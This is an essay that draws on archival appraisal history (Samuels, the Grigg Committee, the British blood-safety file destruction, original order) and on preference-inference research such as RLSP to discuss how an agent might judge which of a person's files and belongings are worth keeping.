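Helen Samuels, the archivist of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started even further from the records. In *Who Controls the Past*, Samuels (1986) observed that the records of modern activities are spread across many institutions. The collection documenting the American Moon programme, she wrote, "exists as a unit only in the mind", because NASA, its contractors and MIT each held part of it. She proposed the documentation strategy, a continuing plan to ensure that evidence of an activity or place survives, whoever holds it.

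The planners choose a topic, recruit advisers from among the people who create and use the records, decide what an adequate record would contain, and then look for it and find a repository for it. Samuels wanted them to ask what should exist before they surveyed what did. A plan for the history of computers, for instance, might call for evidence of every first-generation machine but only of key later ones. If something important went unrecorded, the planners can create a record, as the American Institute of Physics did by interviewing physicists. A plan for the Moon landings might have listed the sharpest pictures of the first moonwalk as something that had to be kept, and Goddard's staff would then have had a reason beyond the needs of the Apollo programme to keep the tapes.

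Few people managed to carry out such a strategy. Malkmus (2008), in *Documentation Strategy*, found more articles about hypothetical projects than about real ones. From 1986 to 1988, a project in western New York tried to document all human activity in the region. Richard Cox, who wrote the case study, called this goal unrealistic. In Milwaukee, the participating archives did not know their own holdings well enough to compare them, and could not or would not change their collecting policies to suit a citywide plan. Frank Boles, a persistent critic, argued that archives are short of money and will put their own institutions first.

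Malkmus nevertheless concluded that the strategy works if the topic is narrow, one institution pays for and administers the project, and knowledgeable people from the community lead it. The physics projects met those conditions. Another 2008 article, *Our Archives, Our Selves*, called the strategy "ultimately unworkable". Malkmus's more limited verdict is easier to defend because the strategy succeeded in physics.

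Most of these obstacles arose because separate institutions had to cooperate, and a household has far fewer people to persuade. An agent could list the records a complete tax year should contain, such as the return, proof of payment and receipts for any deductions. If the proof of payment is missing, an old bank statement that looked disposable becomes the best substitute. The agent could also fill a gap while somebody still remembers the answer, for example by asking who drew the picture in the book and saving the reply with a photograph of the picture.

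Cook's objection to Samuels is harder to answer. He asked how anyone would choose a few topics from the thousands available, and predicted that the choice would always be disputed. Samuels moved towards his position and began to analyse what institutions do, although Cook thought traces of the older approach remained. An agent that picks the themes of somebody's life faces the same difficulty, because a stranger might choose categories such as "career" and "travel", while the owner may think of those years as the time they lived with a particular friend.

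### The British assessment

In Britain, the National Archives' *Appraisal Policy Background Paper* (2004) considered whether functional appraisal should replace the existing system of file reviews. Under that system, departments reviewed a paper file five years after it went out of use, to see whether they still needed it, and reviewed the surviving files for historical value 25 years after their creation. The paper concluded that the practical superiority of functional appraisal was "not proven".

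It gave several reasons. Defining functions takes a long time, and somebody still has to make possibly subjective decisions about particular records. Functions also match poorly with files that departments have arranged by subject or office. The method was developed in places with unmanageable volumes of records, whereas the first British review had already cut the volume. Finally, selecting by function alone could lead archivists to keep material of no research use and reject material that showed, for example, how social attitudes had changed.

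The assessment was an argument and included no side-by-side trial of the two systems, and it came from an institution that considered its own system "outstandingly effective". Its point about volume is still fair. If the owner has only forty documents, an agent has little reason to build a theory of the owner's life before reading them.

The British and Canadian archivists disagreed most clearly about case files. The National Archives thought functional appraisal was hard to apply to them, because their value depends on what they contain and who might want it. Bailey thought macroappraisal particularly well suited to agencies that produce masses of them. Both can be right, because they were trying to settle different things. Knowing what a programme was for helps an archivist decide how few files are needed to show how it worked, but not which applicant a biographer will want to read about.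 Similarly, if the three near-identical photos record a picnic, one is enough to show that it took place, but the agent can't work out from the picnic which of the three the owner likes.

The British paper found functional appraisal most useful for electronic records. Archivists cannot safely leave these for 25 years, since software changes and information about the files disappears. They also cannot tell much from appearance, because an electronic draft can look as finished as the final version. Analyzing functions lets them make at least a preliminary decision early on, without hindsight and without studying the content. Not having to study the content also helps an agent protect privacy, since an owner may be willing to let it learn that a folder holds letters from a hospital but not to let it read them.

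### Projects and roles on a laptop

To apply macroappraisal to one person, an agent would infer the owner's projects and roles, rank them by importance, and give each item the rank of the activity it served. It would learn from folder names, calendars and correspondence that the owner has been a taxpayer, a student and a parent. FileGram's results suggest that a log of what the owner did to the files would also help.

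Cook's signs of importance need adapting to personal belongings. Legal duties and the effect on other people still count. The hours and money an owner spent on an activity correspond to staff and budgets, and they mislead in the same way. A branch with only 270 staff ran one of Canada's main welfare programmes. Similarly, an owner may value the one afternoon they spent recording their father more than a job they disliked that took 2,000 hours a year.

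The method helps most with items that look worthless on their own. The 2019 tax return, for example, belongs to a legal obligation that may still be open. A file called "data_old2" in a thesis folder may look like clutter but hold the measurements behind the main result. The method may even help with the 2014 recording. If the calendar shows a thesis interview that afternoon, the agent can probably tell what the recording is without playing it.

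An item may still be worth keeping after the activity it served has ended. A cable loses most of its value when the device it fitted is gone, but records often become more valuable. An owner who finished a thesis long ago can no longer repeat the measurements, so the original records would be hard to replace.

Items can also inherit too much value from an important project. The thesis folder probably contains an installer for some reference software and dozens of articles that any library could supply again. Bailey found the same problem at the Medical Research Council, where grants made up nearly all of the work but most individual grant files were not worth keeping. The remedy is to divide the project into smaller activities, such as collecting data, installing software and writing, and rank each one separately.

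Deleting every file from an unimportant activity is more dangerous than keeping every file from an important one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thesis folder and a folder from an old job hold 400 files each, and that the owner would miss 40 files from the first and 4 from the second. An agent that keeps the whole thesis folder stores 360 unneeded files, which use a little disk space. If it also deletes the whole job folder, the owner loses 4 files they would miss.

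Spot checks are poor protection against this. If a folder of 1,000 files contains one the owner would miss, a random sample of 30 has a 3% chance of including it. Even if the folder contains 50 such files, the sample has about a 21% chance of including none of them. Cook told archivists to investigate the most important functions first, because that often let them eliminate the records of lesser ones. An agent with time to read should spend most of that time on the folders it is about to delete.

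The drawing is the hardest case because it served no project. Cook allowed for records that mattered in themselves, such as original treaties with indigenous peoples, sealed proclamations and hand-painted scrolls. He could treat them as exceptions because they made up a tiny fraction of government records, but in a spare room, items that matter in themselves may be most of what the owner cares about.

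Assigning the drawing to the owner's role as a parent, which surely ranks near the top, doesn't fix the method. Every invoice for school lunches belongs to that role too, and has a much clearer connection with bringing up a child. If both inherit the same importance, the ranking doesn't help the agent decide which to keep. The agent does better to treat an item with no known activity as unexplained, and abstain, than to put it at the bottom of the ranking.

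## Whether continued use shows that a thing is valued

An agent that cannot work out what activity an item served can still ask whether anybody uses it. This is a proxy test, which replaces the question that matters with an easier one. It is attractive because evidence of use is easy to find. Many computers record when somebody last opened a file, and dust on a box of cables shows almost as clearly that nobody has used it recently. The British government adopted a test of this kind in the 1950s on the advice of a committee under Sir James Grigg, a former secretary of state for war. Departments were to stop asking whether their papers were historically important and ask whether they still needed them.

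### The Grigg Committee's substitute question

Grigg's Committee on Departmental Records (1954) was trying to solve a staffing problem. New documents were filling over half a mile of shelving a year at the Home Office and 12 miles at the Ministry of Supply. Under the rules of the time, somebody had to examine nearly every paper for historical or legal importance and for possible use in social or economic research. The job was so large that departments could give it only to junior staff. A clerk who had spent years registering letters about army blankets would know whether colleagues still asked for those letters, but would have no experience that helped in guessing what an economic historian might want in fifty years.

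The committee therefore asked reviewers whether the department was likely to need the paper any longer for its own purposes, which was a question they could answer. It accepted that the change was legitimate only if the old and new questions were "in practice synonymous". But it explained that phrase more loosely, requiring only that the papers a department kept for its own purposes include those that a correct judgement of historical importance would have kept. The test could keep any amount of other material, provided that it wrongly discarded very few papers.

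The committee thought that departments would meet this condition if they observed three provisos:

1. They must answer soon after a paper goes out of active use. A department asked after 50 years would give a different answer from one asked after five, and the committee preferred too short a wait to too long a one.
2. "Departmental purposes" must include the chance of needing the paper as a precedent. Meat rationing was due to end in 1954, but the main papers about it should stay because the government might have to bring rationing back.
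3. "Particular instance" papers, such as sickness benefit claims and tax returns, need separate arrangements. One claim may be of little importance, but a large group or a sample can reveal a social or economic trend.

The argument is plausible mainly because of the rule about precedents. The rule covers papers that show a department's legal authority, organisation, policies and procedures, which is close to what Schellenberg called evidential value. A department that takes the rule seriously will keep much of what a historian of government wants, even if nobody there is thinking about history. Without the rule, the new question would mean little more than whether anybody was working on the papers, and departments would have thrown out the rationing papers as well as the ration books.

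These proposals created the British system of reviews at five and 25 years. Departments estimated that they could destroy between 50 and 90% of their papers at the first review. By the second, far fewer papers would remain and the events would be easier to put in perspective, so a departmental officer and a representative of the public archive could judge historical importance directly. The departments' estimate measures how much shelf space the test would free, but it doesn't measure how often the test would be wrong.

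Some of the committee's practical rules would suit an agent. It wanted departments to close every file after a fixed period and start a new one, because otherwise a single recent letter could make decades of old correspondence look active. Staff who still consulted the older papers would mark this on the cover. Similarly, one new download makes a whole laptop folder look recently used. The committee also wanted reviewers to judge whole files by their titles, which works only if the titles are accurate. Some departments objected that they would still have to read every paper, because important ones turned up in files with dull names. The committee replied that a registry with that problem was already failing at its main job, which was finding things.

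The committee was most worried about supervision. In departments that reviewed their papers badly, the senior officers nominally in charge had little idea what their staff were doing, and the staff contradicted what the officers had told the committee. Nobody would notice a bad review during normal work, so the committee recommended a capable record officer in every department and regular test checks. A sample of the kept files would show whether reviewers were keeping too much. The checks should also catch reviewers who were destroying too much, and staff would start asking for the missing files.

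Requests for missing files are a useful warning, but only about the department's own needs. If a reviewer destroys a file that a historian would have valued but the department will never want, nobody in the department will ask for it. The requests can therefore show how well reviewers predict the department's needs, but not whether those needs are a good guide to what historians will value. The committee conceded that its system would undoubtedly destroy some material that future historians would have wanted, but it expected the loss to be smaller than under any other system that departments could operate in practice.

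### Two verdicts on the British system

Fifty years later, the National Archives, the successor to the Public Record Office, reported that checks had indicated departments were not discarding historical material at the first review. This is the most direct evidence in the test's favour, but it has limits. The archive had helped to run the system it was reporting on. Reviewers had also not relied purely on the substitute question, because the archive had advised them to consider historical value at the first review in a few cases. Finally, anyone who checks discarded files can only apply the ideas about history that are current at the time.

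Paul Rock, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, reached a very different conclusion after looking for the papers. In 2009 the prime minister appointed him and two other scholars to write the official history of criminal justice from 1959 to 1997, and they soon found that much of the record had gone. In *'The dreadful flood of documents'*, Rock (2016) argues that the reform came mainly from a desire to save money, labour and space, and that much material of scholarly interest disappeared as a result. The minister of works had told Winston Churchill, then prime minister, that the government would have to spend £300,000 on filing cabinets in 1952, and Churchill suggested devoting more attention to destroying old papers. According to Rock, nobody seems to have considered extra permanent storage a viable solution.

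The motive does not settle whether the test was a good one, since people can adopt a sound method to save money. Rock's experience in the archive is stronger evidence, because he is the kind of later user whose needs the substitute question was supposed to protect. It suggests that, at least in his field, departments did not keep everything a historian would have kept. But his criticism covers the whole system, and some of the losses may have come at the 25-year review, when reviewers did consider history. The committee had also promised only that no other workable system would lose less, and he cannot show that one would have.

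Rock finds it ironic that the committee thought little of Jenkinson's working methods at the Public Record Office but warmly endorsed his belief that neither historians nor archivists could identify what would matter later. The committee's substitute question also resembles his rule that offices should select papers according to their own practical needs.

### The destroyed blood-safety files

In the 1990s, Britain's Department of Health destroyed files it still needed. They belonged to the Advisory Committee on the Virological Safety of Blood, which first met in 1989 and advised on matters such as screening donated blood for hepatitis C. The United Kingdom introduced that screening later than other developed countries, and infected patients wanted to know why. Volume 7 of the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) traces what happened to the files.

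The department's rules came from the Grigg system. A 1971 guide repeated the warning that a department's uses for its papers include precedent, and told reviewers not to destroy papers merely because an activity had ended. Files on how the department formed its policies were supposed to be kept until the 25-year review. In February and March 1993, staff in the section that held the blood-safety files closed them and, as was normal practice, marked each one for review five years after its last document.

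According to an internal audit in 2000, somebody overrode those dates in July 1993, marked volumes 4 to 17 for destruction on dates between one and four and a half years away, and sent them to the department's file store. These volumes held the committee's minutes and background papers from May 1989 to February 1992. The store destroyed them as instructed. Volume 4 was destroyed in September 1994, nearly ten months before its original review date, and the rest between October 1997 and November 1998.

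The department had two chances to limit the damage. Officials learned in June 1995 that volume 4 had gone, but nobody recalled the other volumes, which stayed in the store for more than two more years. The committee's chairman, Jeremy Metters, also kept extensive papers of his own, but somebody destroyed them shortly after he retired in August 1999. Lawyers and officials later recovered many of the documents, but not all, from other people's copies.

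The auditors blamed an "arbitrary and unjustified decision", most likely by an inexperienced member of staff who did not know what the files were. The inquiry rejected this as speculation, because the auditors had never found out who made the decision and had not interviewed several of the people involved. General disorder was not a convincing explanation either, because it would have led staff to mark files on many subjects for destruction by mistake, and the only files known to have been wrongly marked concerned the safety of blood.

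Some evidence suggested an innocent explanation. No individual had an obvious personal advantage to gain, and somebody may have thought the committee's papers were obsolete because ministers had agreed in February 1993 to replace it. The inquiry still concluded that, more likely than not, a civil servant authorised the destruction because the files contained material about the delays in hepatitis C screening, which would make it "a deliberate attempt to make the truth more difficult to reveal". It called any conclusion tentative, could not identify the person, and thought it almost certain that nobody at the top had organised the destruction.

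The case is mainly evidence against the way the department applied the test. Answering the substitute question honestly would have saved the files, because officials expected patients to sue over hepatitis C and the department would need the papers to defend itself. But somebody bypassed the question by replacing a review date with a destruction date.

It also exposes a weakness in the test, which leaves the answer to the office whose conduct the papers record. A department can need a file and still want it gone. Grigg's safeguards were designed to catch carelessness, and sample checks by a department's own managers are much less useful against a colleague who wants something to disappear. The patients' interest in the papers counted only indirectly, through the department's need for precedents and a legal defence. An agent should be similarly careful when a flatmate who owes rent says that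 nobody needs the old rent records.

### Counting what researchers ask for

Archives can measure use by outsiders as well as by the creator, because readers have to request the papers they want to see. The American archivist Mark Greene argued that archivists should appraise records by researchers' use of them. If readers constantly ask for court records and ignore duplicate invoices, an archive with limited shelves has a reason to collect more court records, based on evidence about real people rather than a theory of what society values.

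Cook objected that this turns the archivist into Ham's weathervane. Counting past requests avoids some of this criticism, because the archivist no longer has to imagine what researchers might want. But an archivist who uses the counts to decide what to keep permanently is still predicting that future readers will want the same things.

The British armed forces relied on a prediction of this kind. In the year to September 1952, the War Office received about 29,000 enquiries that required it to look up a service record. In its experience, interest in a record ended a few years after the person died, and it suggested keeping the records for 60 years for administrative purposes. That was a fair reading of the enquiries it was receiving, but they could not yet include any from great-grandchildren who might one day want to know where a soldier had served.

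Request counts also depend on earlier choices. Readers can ask only for what an archive has kept, and they are unlikely to ask for what it has never catalogued, however good the contents are. If the archivist destroys an uncatalogued box because nobody requested it, later request counts will never show that this was a mistake. The counts are much safer as a guide to which boxes to catalogue or keep near the reading room, because the archivist can move a box closer if it turns out to be popular.

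### How a low error rate can hide a large loss

An agent that deletes whatever nobody has opened lately may appear very accurate. In an invented example, a laptop holds 1,000 files. Its owner values 50 of them and has recently opened 200 files, including 40 of the valued ones.

| | Valued | Not valued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently opened | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not recently opened | 10 | 790 | 800 |
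| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The agent deletes the 800 unopened files, including ten that the owner valued. It could truthfully report that 98.75% of its deletions were correct, but those ten files were a fifth of everything the owner valued.

The two percentages differ so much because they divide the same ten mistakes by different totals. Most files on the laptop are worthless to the owner, so almost any rule for deleting them will be right most of the time. An agent that picked 800 files at random would be wrong in only 5% of its deletions, but it would lose about 40 of the 50 valued files. Using the date of last use cuts that expected loss to ten, so the date is evidence of what the owner values. But a rule based on it still fails Grigg's condition that the files kept should include the valued ones.

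The average can also hide which valued files the agent loses. Suppose 25 of the 50 are working documents and the other 25 are keepsakes, and the owner has recently opened 24 of the working documents and 16 of the keepsakes. The agent then loses one working document (4%) and nine keepsakes (36%). An owner who tests the agent by looking for last month's spreadsheets will find nearly all of them and conclude that it works well.

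Whether the deletion was worthwhile depends on what the owner gains from it. The agent has removed 790 unwanted files, but also ten valued ones. If losing a valued file does more than 79 times as much harm as removing an unwanted one does good, the owner would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. That is quite likely for small files on a half-empty disk, because removing them brings almost no benefit.

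### What the test does to private belongings

Grigg's question was better than a date of last use because somebody who knew the department's work had to forecast whether the department would need a paper again, taking unusual circumstances into account. An agent that looks only at the date makes no such forecast, so it would discard the tax return and the cables along with the real rubbish.

The date can also make something look valued when it isn't. The browser reads its cache all day, so a test of recent use would keep the one item that is safe to delete. On some computers, a backup program or the agent's own inspection can make a file look recently opened. The drawing passes the test while its owner is reading the book it marks and fails a few months after they finish, although their feelings about the drawing may not have changed.

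The committee's provisos can be adapted to a home with some effort. The rule about precedents would protect the tax return and perhaps the cables. The special arrangements for "particular instance" papers suggest keeping a selection from a stack of sixty drawings by the same child, since each sheet may matter little but a selection would show the child growing up. None of the provisos helps much with the single recording of a parent's voice. The committee could argue that departments need roughly the papers that historians of government want, because both are concerned with what the department did, but there is no comparable reason to expect people to use the things they love frequently.

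### Studies of people's own files

Research on personal files confirms that keeping something is weak evidence of wanting it. In *Forgotten But Not Gone* (2018), Khan, Hyun and colleagues showed 100 people ten files each from their own Dropbox or Google Drive accounts and asked where each file had come from and whether they remembered storing it. The accounts included files people had kept "simply out of momentum, rather than intention".

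Three of the same researchers then helped build a program that predicts what owners want done with their files. For *Helping Users Automatically Find and Manage Sensitive, Expendable Files in Cloud Storage* (2021), Khan, Tran and colleagues interviewed 17 people about what made files useful or sensitive. They then asked 108 cloud-storage users about 3,525 of the users' own files. Participants rated whether each file was worth keeping and whether it would be risky for somebody else to see it. They also chose whether to keep the file as it was, delete it or protect it with extra security.

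The resulting program, Aletheia, uses information such as a file's type, size, contents and sharing settings. It predicted the owner's choice correctly for 79% of files, compared with 53% for a program that always predicted "keep". It did best when it first estimated how useful and how sensitive the owner would consider the file, then predicted the decision from those estimates. Predicting the decision directly from the file's features was correct for 69% of files. This supports estimating what the owner thinks of an item, even roughly, before deciding what to do with it.

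The study also tested age as a proxy fairly directly. The researchers ranked files by how long ago they were last modified, and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 on how well it picked out the files that owners did not think worth keeping. For documents, a ranking that combined age with file type scored 0.65, against 0.82 for Aletheia. For images, the best simple ranking used age alone and scored only 0.35, about the same as a random order, against 0.71 for Aletheia. People seldom edit a photograph after they take it, so the date of last modification is a particularly poor guide for images, and the date of last opening might do better.

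Aletheia's mistakes matter more than its overall score if an agent is going to act on its predictions. The program predicted "delete" for 9% of the files that owners wanted to keep and 7% of those they wanted to protect. With the study's mix of choices, an agent that followed these predictions would delete about 350 of every 1,000 files, including about 50 that the owners wanted. Owners would lose about 9% of the files they wanted. In the invented laptop, a far smaller proportion of the deletions was wrong, but the owner lost a larger share of what they valued. The figures would be somewhat different for an ordinary account, because the researchers deliberately looked for sensitive files.

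A program given participants' exact ratings of each file's usefulness and sensitivity would have predicted 90% of their choices. This is weaker support for judging files by usefulness than it seems, because the researchers measured usefulness by asking people whether they agreed that "I consider this file worth keeping". The ratings therefore practically included the answer, and the program would still have got one file in ten wrong. Khan and colleagues concluded that a system should ask the owner to confirm rather than delete files automatically.

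Owners also sometimes change their minds. About eight months after the first survey, 16 participants looked again at 160 files they had wanted to delete or protect. Of the 136 files marked for deletion, they now wanted to save about 14%. Some had realised that a file might be useful after all, and others had been reminded of why they liked it. One wrote, "Upon seeing the photo again, it brings back good memories." If the researchers had deleted the marked files right after the first survey, they would have followed the participants' explicit wishes and still destroyed things those people later wanted.

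Only one of the 16 deleted the files by hand during those eight months. An agent that found the files still in the accounts might have inferred that their owners wanted them, and it would have been wrong about most of the files. The group was small, and the researchers had picked people who wanted to delete or protect a good many files, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people. Still, most computer users have probably kept files they meant to delete.

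*Deletion Considered Harmful* (Englefield and Beale, 2025) lists explanations from earlier research for why people leave things alone, including caution, lack of time, sentiment and, from Whittaker and Hirschberg's 2001 study of personal paper archives, the value that people currently see in an item. Only sentiment and perceived value give an agent much reason to think that the owner cares about a particular item. If someone keeps everything out of caution, or because sorting takes too long, the fact that they kept the voice recording doesn't show whether they value it.

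Englefield and Beale surveyed 51 people who regularly used computers, mostly for work, and found that they deleted little. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical score was 0.25 for deleting material that was no longer useful, compared with 0.875 for filing material in named categories. The most diligent organisers were among the least likely to delete. In the largest group that the researchers identified, people filed nearly everything promptly and had an average deletion score of 0.09. These results suggest that tidy owners mostly file their rubbish instead of deleting it, so an agent can't assume that everything they have kept matters to them.

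People who deleted more also reported slightly more trouble finding things. For material in current use, people who deleted little agreed in 88% of their answers that they could usually find what they wanted, compared with 78% for people who deleted a lot. For material from earlier projects, the figures were 66% and 55%. Englefield and Beale conclude that deletion is counterproductive, but a survey of this kind cannot establish that. The correlations were small, participants rated their own success, and people who already struggle to find things may delete more in the hope of fixing the problem.

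Their practical suggestion does not depend on that conclusion. They recommend hiding rarely used material while keeping it within reach, and point out that many programs already do something similar by listing recently opened documents first. The date of last use is a good guide to what to hide. If the agent moves the 800 unopened files out of sight, the owner can still find any of the ten valued ones by searching a little longer.

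## What the arrangement of a room or folder reveals

An agent that moves 800 files out of sight can lose information even if it deletes nothing, because where the owner put a file is evidence of what it is and why they kept it. A sound file called "rec_0412" reveals little on its own, but if it sits in a folder with a scan of the father's birth certificate and the order of service from his funeral, the agent has a good reason to keep it. Archivists have protected this kind of evidence since the nineteenth century, and AI researchers have more recently tried to make machines use it.

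### Original order and respect des fonds

Archivists follow two related rules. Respect des fonds, which the French interior ministry set out in 1841, requires them to keep the records of one person, family or organisation together and separate from anybody else's, even those on the same subject. Original order requires them to keep those records in the arrangement their creator gave them. The Prussian state archives adopted both rules in 1881. French archivists had often followed only the first, sorting the contents of each body of records by year or subject.

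Keeping records in their original order preserves connections that no single document contains. If a letter of complaint sits directly behind an engineer's report, somebody probably read the two together before making a decision. An archivist who put all the letters in one box and all the reports in another would keep every page but lose that evidence.

Records don't always reach an archive in their original order. The archivist puts back any file that has clearly slipped out of sequence, and may have to create an order if none is discernible. Schellenberg thought that archivists should normally try to understand the creator's system, but should feel free to rearrange records to make them easier to understand. He pointed out that the rule of keeping the original order came from countries where registry clerks kept government files in order before the archive received them. By the 1960s, offices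 often sent their papers without any comprehensible system. A spare room also has no clerk to keep it in order, so its arrangement may not follow a system.

Archivists disagree about how far the rule of original order applies to personal papers. Some think people rarely store their own papers in a meaningful way, while others value even a muddle as evidence of the person's character or state of mind. Jennifer Meehan, an archivist, suggested treating original order as a means of understanding personal papers rather than an end in itself. An agent can do the same by asking how an arrangement came about before relying on it. One click re-sorts a folder by name or date, so the order on screen may reflect only the last click. The folder a file is in usually means more, because somebody had to make the folder and move the file there.

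If the agent finds no order in a downloads folder, the arrangement gives it no evidence about whether the owner wants the files. Before it moves anything, it should save a list of where everything is, because it can't work out the owner's arrangement from the new one.

### Simulating the past

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) first stated a similar idea for machines. By the time a robot starts work in a room, the people using it have already arranged it partly to suit themselves. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact although she has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. The carpet reveals much less, because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

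Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers every sequence of events that could have produced the room. It describes the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and represents what Alice wants as a set of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature. The probability of finding the room in its present state is then a sum:

P(room | θ) = the sum of P(past | θ) over every past that ends in this room

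RLSP calculates the probability of a possible past by multiplying together the probability of its starting point, the probability that Alice would choose each action, and the probability that each action would have the effect it had. Alice usually chooses the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, much as in the choice rule Jeon and colleagues use.

In an invented example, Alice has crossed a room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which would break a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the safe route half the time, and the chance that the vase is still intact is 1 in 1,024. If she cares enough to take the safe route 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%. An intact vase is therefore about 600 times as likely if she cares.

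RLSP finds suitable weights in small steps:

1. It starts with a guess at θ.
2. For each possible past, it works out which change to θ would make Alice's actions in that past more likely. Broadly, it compares the features she would have met in that past with the features that someone with the current weights would be expected to meet.
3. It averages these changes, giving each past a weight equal to its probability given the room and the current θ.
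4. It adjusts θ a little in the resulting direction and repeats the process.

The third step in symbols is:

∇ ln P(room | θ) = the sum of P(past | room, θ) × ∇ ln P(past | θ) over all pasts

Here ∇ means the direction of change in θ that raises the quantity fastest. If the first guess is that Alice doesn't care about the vase, she should have broken it in many of the simulated futures. But it is unbroken in every past that ends in the observed room, so RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight.

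The robot then multiplies its instruction by a number, λ, that sets how much the instruction counts, and adds the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unrealistic. The robot already knows how everything in the room behaves, and the researchers wrote the list of features by hand.

### Penalties on irreversible change

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three simpler methods. One followed the instruction literally, and another also penalised any change in the room's features. The third used relative reachability, a penalty on changes that the robot cannot undo, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues set out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). As the review *Low impact agency* (2023) explains, it compares the situations the robot can still bring about with those it could have brought about if it had done nothing:

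penalty = the average, over all states s, of max(0, R(doing nothing, s) − R(now, s))

R measures how easily the robot can reach state s. In the version that Shah and colleagues tested, R does not depend on how long the robot takes to get there. Suppose a room has four possible states, because the robot can be on the left or the right and the vase can be intact or broken. The robot can reach all four while the vase is intact. Once it breaks the vase, it can never reach the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

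The tests took place in five small simulated worlds made of squares, one of them with two different instructions.

| Test | Literal instruction | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
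| Batteries, incomplete instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train test, a toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that was penalised for any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, since caring about it would not help explain the state of the room. In the apple test, the robot has no instructions, but a basket that used to be empty holds two apples. The robot using RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples and continued picking them.

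In the battery tests, the train stops unless it gets a new battery within ten steps, and the incomplete instruction mentions only the purple door. Both penalties count using a battery as damage. RLSP kept the train running, but its inference about Alice was partly wrong. The room had started with two batteries and now had one, and the train was working. The room would look almost the same whether Alice had wanted the train to run or wanted fewer batteries, so RLSP inferred that she wanted a working train and disliked batteries.

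The mistake did no harm in the test because both supposed wishes led the robot to put the battery in the train. In a clear-out, though, an agent that thinks the owner dislikes batteries might throw the last one away. A half-empty pack of printer paper could mislead it in the same way. To avoid this, the agent has to consider whether the owner used the missing items or got rid of them.

RLSP failed the last test because Alice had never needed to avoid the vase. She started in one corner, and no sensible route to her goal went near the vase, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase on its way to a different goal. When the researchers didn't specify where Alice had started, RLSP also considered starting points from which her shortest route would have broken the vase, and the robot avoided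 it.

A box of cables on a high shelf is like the far-away vase. If the owner has never needed the shelf for anything else, they have had no reason to decide whether to keep the box. Its presence is therefore little evidence either way, and an agent with no other information should abstain.

The two penalties protected the far-away vase because they don't depend on what Alice wants. For the same reason, an agent can't use either to decide what to discard, because binning a used envelope is as irreversible as binning the drawing. A penalty on irreversible change can still help an agent decide where to be careful. Clearing the cache would incur only a small penalty, since the browser can rebuild it.

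### Why a request to clear out changes the evidence

RLSP assumes that Alice made the room roughly as she wanted it, so the reward it infers is usually highest if the robot leaves everything alone. But an owner who asks for a clear-out doesn't want the room as it is. Shah and colleagues recognise that an inferred wish to keep things as they are will often conflict with an instruction to change them. Adjusting λ doesn't resolve the conflict, because the robot does nothing if λ is too small and ignores what it could have learned from the room if λ is too large.

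They suggest separating the task Alice was pursuing from the conditions she respected while doing it. In the spare room, for example, the owner may have let boxes pile up while always keeping a child's drawings flat and dry. The agent should treat the care over the drawings, but not the number of boxes, as evidence of a lasting preference.

The agent also has to estimate how long the owner has been shaping the room. When RLSP was set to assume too short a history, it learned little, since one or two actions could have served many purposes. When it was set to assume too long a history, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at inferring what Alice wanted done, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps appears not to want apples much. At home, the number of years matters less than how often the owner had to choose. Packing a drawing for three house moves is better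 evidence of affection than leaving it in the same drawer for twenty years.

### Later versions

Jeon and colleagues treat the state of a room as a choice from all the states it could have been in. Their formula scores each state by the average reward of the pasts that lead to it, then compares the scores. This fits the idea into their general theory but loses information about how easily each state arises by accident. If Alice cares about nothing, every state comes out equally likely. The original sum accounts for the fact that a careless person would probably have broken the vase by now.

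Neither version suits a real house, which has too many possible pasts to list. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the full list with a sample. Its program, Deep RLSP, trains neural networks to work backwards from the present, guessing the person's last action and the state before it, then the action before that. The program then simulates forwards from the earlier state it reaches, using what someone with the current weights would do. If the backward simulations contain intact vases and the forward ones contain broken vases, it lowers the weight on broken vases. Deep RLSP also learns its own features, although the researchers supplied them when they repeated the 2019 tests. In those tests, it recovered the right behaviour wherever the original method had.

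The researchers also tested Deep RLSP on simulated moving bodies, including a two-legged runner called the cheetah. A controller trained with the true reward scored 13,236 for running forwards. From a single snapshot of that controller in action, Deep RLSP scored 4,591, and from ten it scored 6,917. A much simpler method, which rewards the robot for staying similar to the snapshot, scored 6,466 from one. For running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP 5,730. But the simpler method failed to balance a pendulum, and when the researchers tried to get the cheetah to balance on one leg, it produced nothing like the original behaviour, while Deep RLSP did fairly well.

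These results show that one snapshot can contain a surprising amount of information, but the snapshots included the speed of every joint, and a photograph of a spare room contains nothing comparable. The simulations also went back at most ten steps, because errors in the learned models build up, and the researchers found those models hard to train.

Lindner and colleagues mention two problems that matter a great deal in a home. If Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, its state doesn't reveal how clean he would like it. The method also assumes that one person produced everything in the room. Respect des fonds suggests partly solving the second problem by separating the owner's belongings from the flatmate's before inferring anything about either.

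Most tidying programs learn from either the current arrangement or past ones, but some recent work combines the two. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects in pictured fridges, pantries and similar spaces, then tested how well programs could predict where each person would put the remaining objects. A program that used only the current arrangement was right 37% of the time, the best program that used only past arrangements 44%, and the best that used both 59%.

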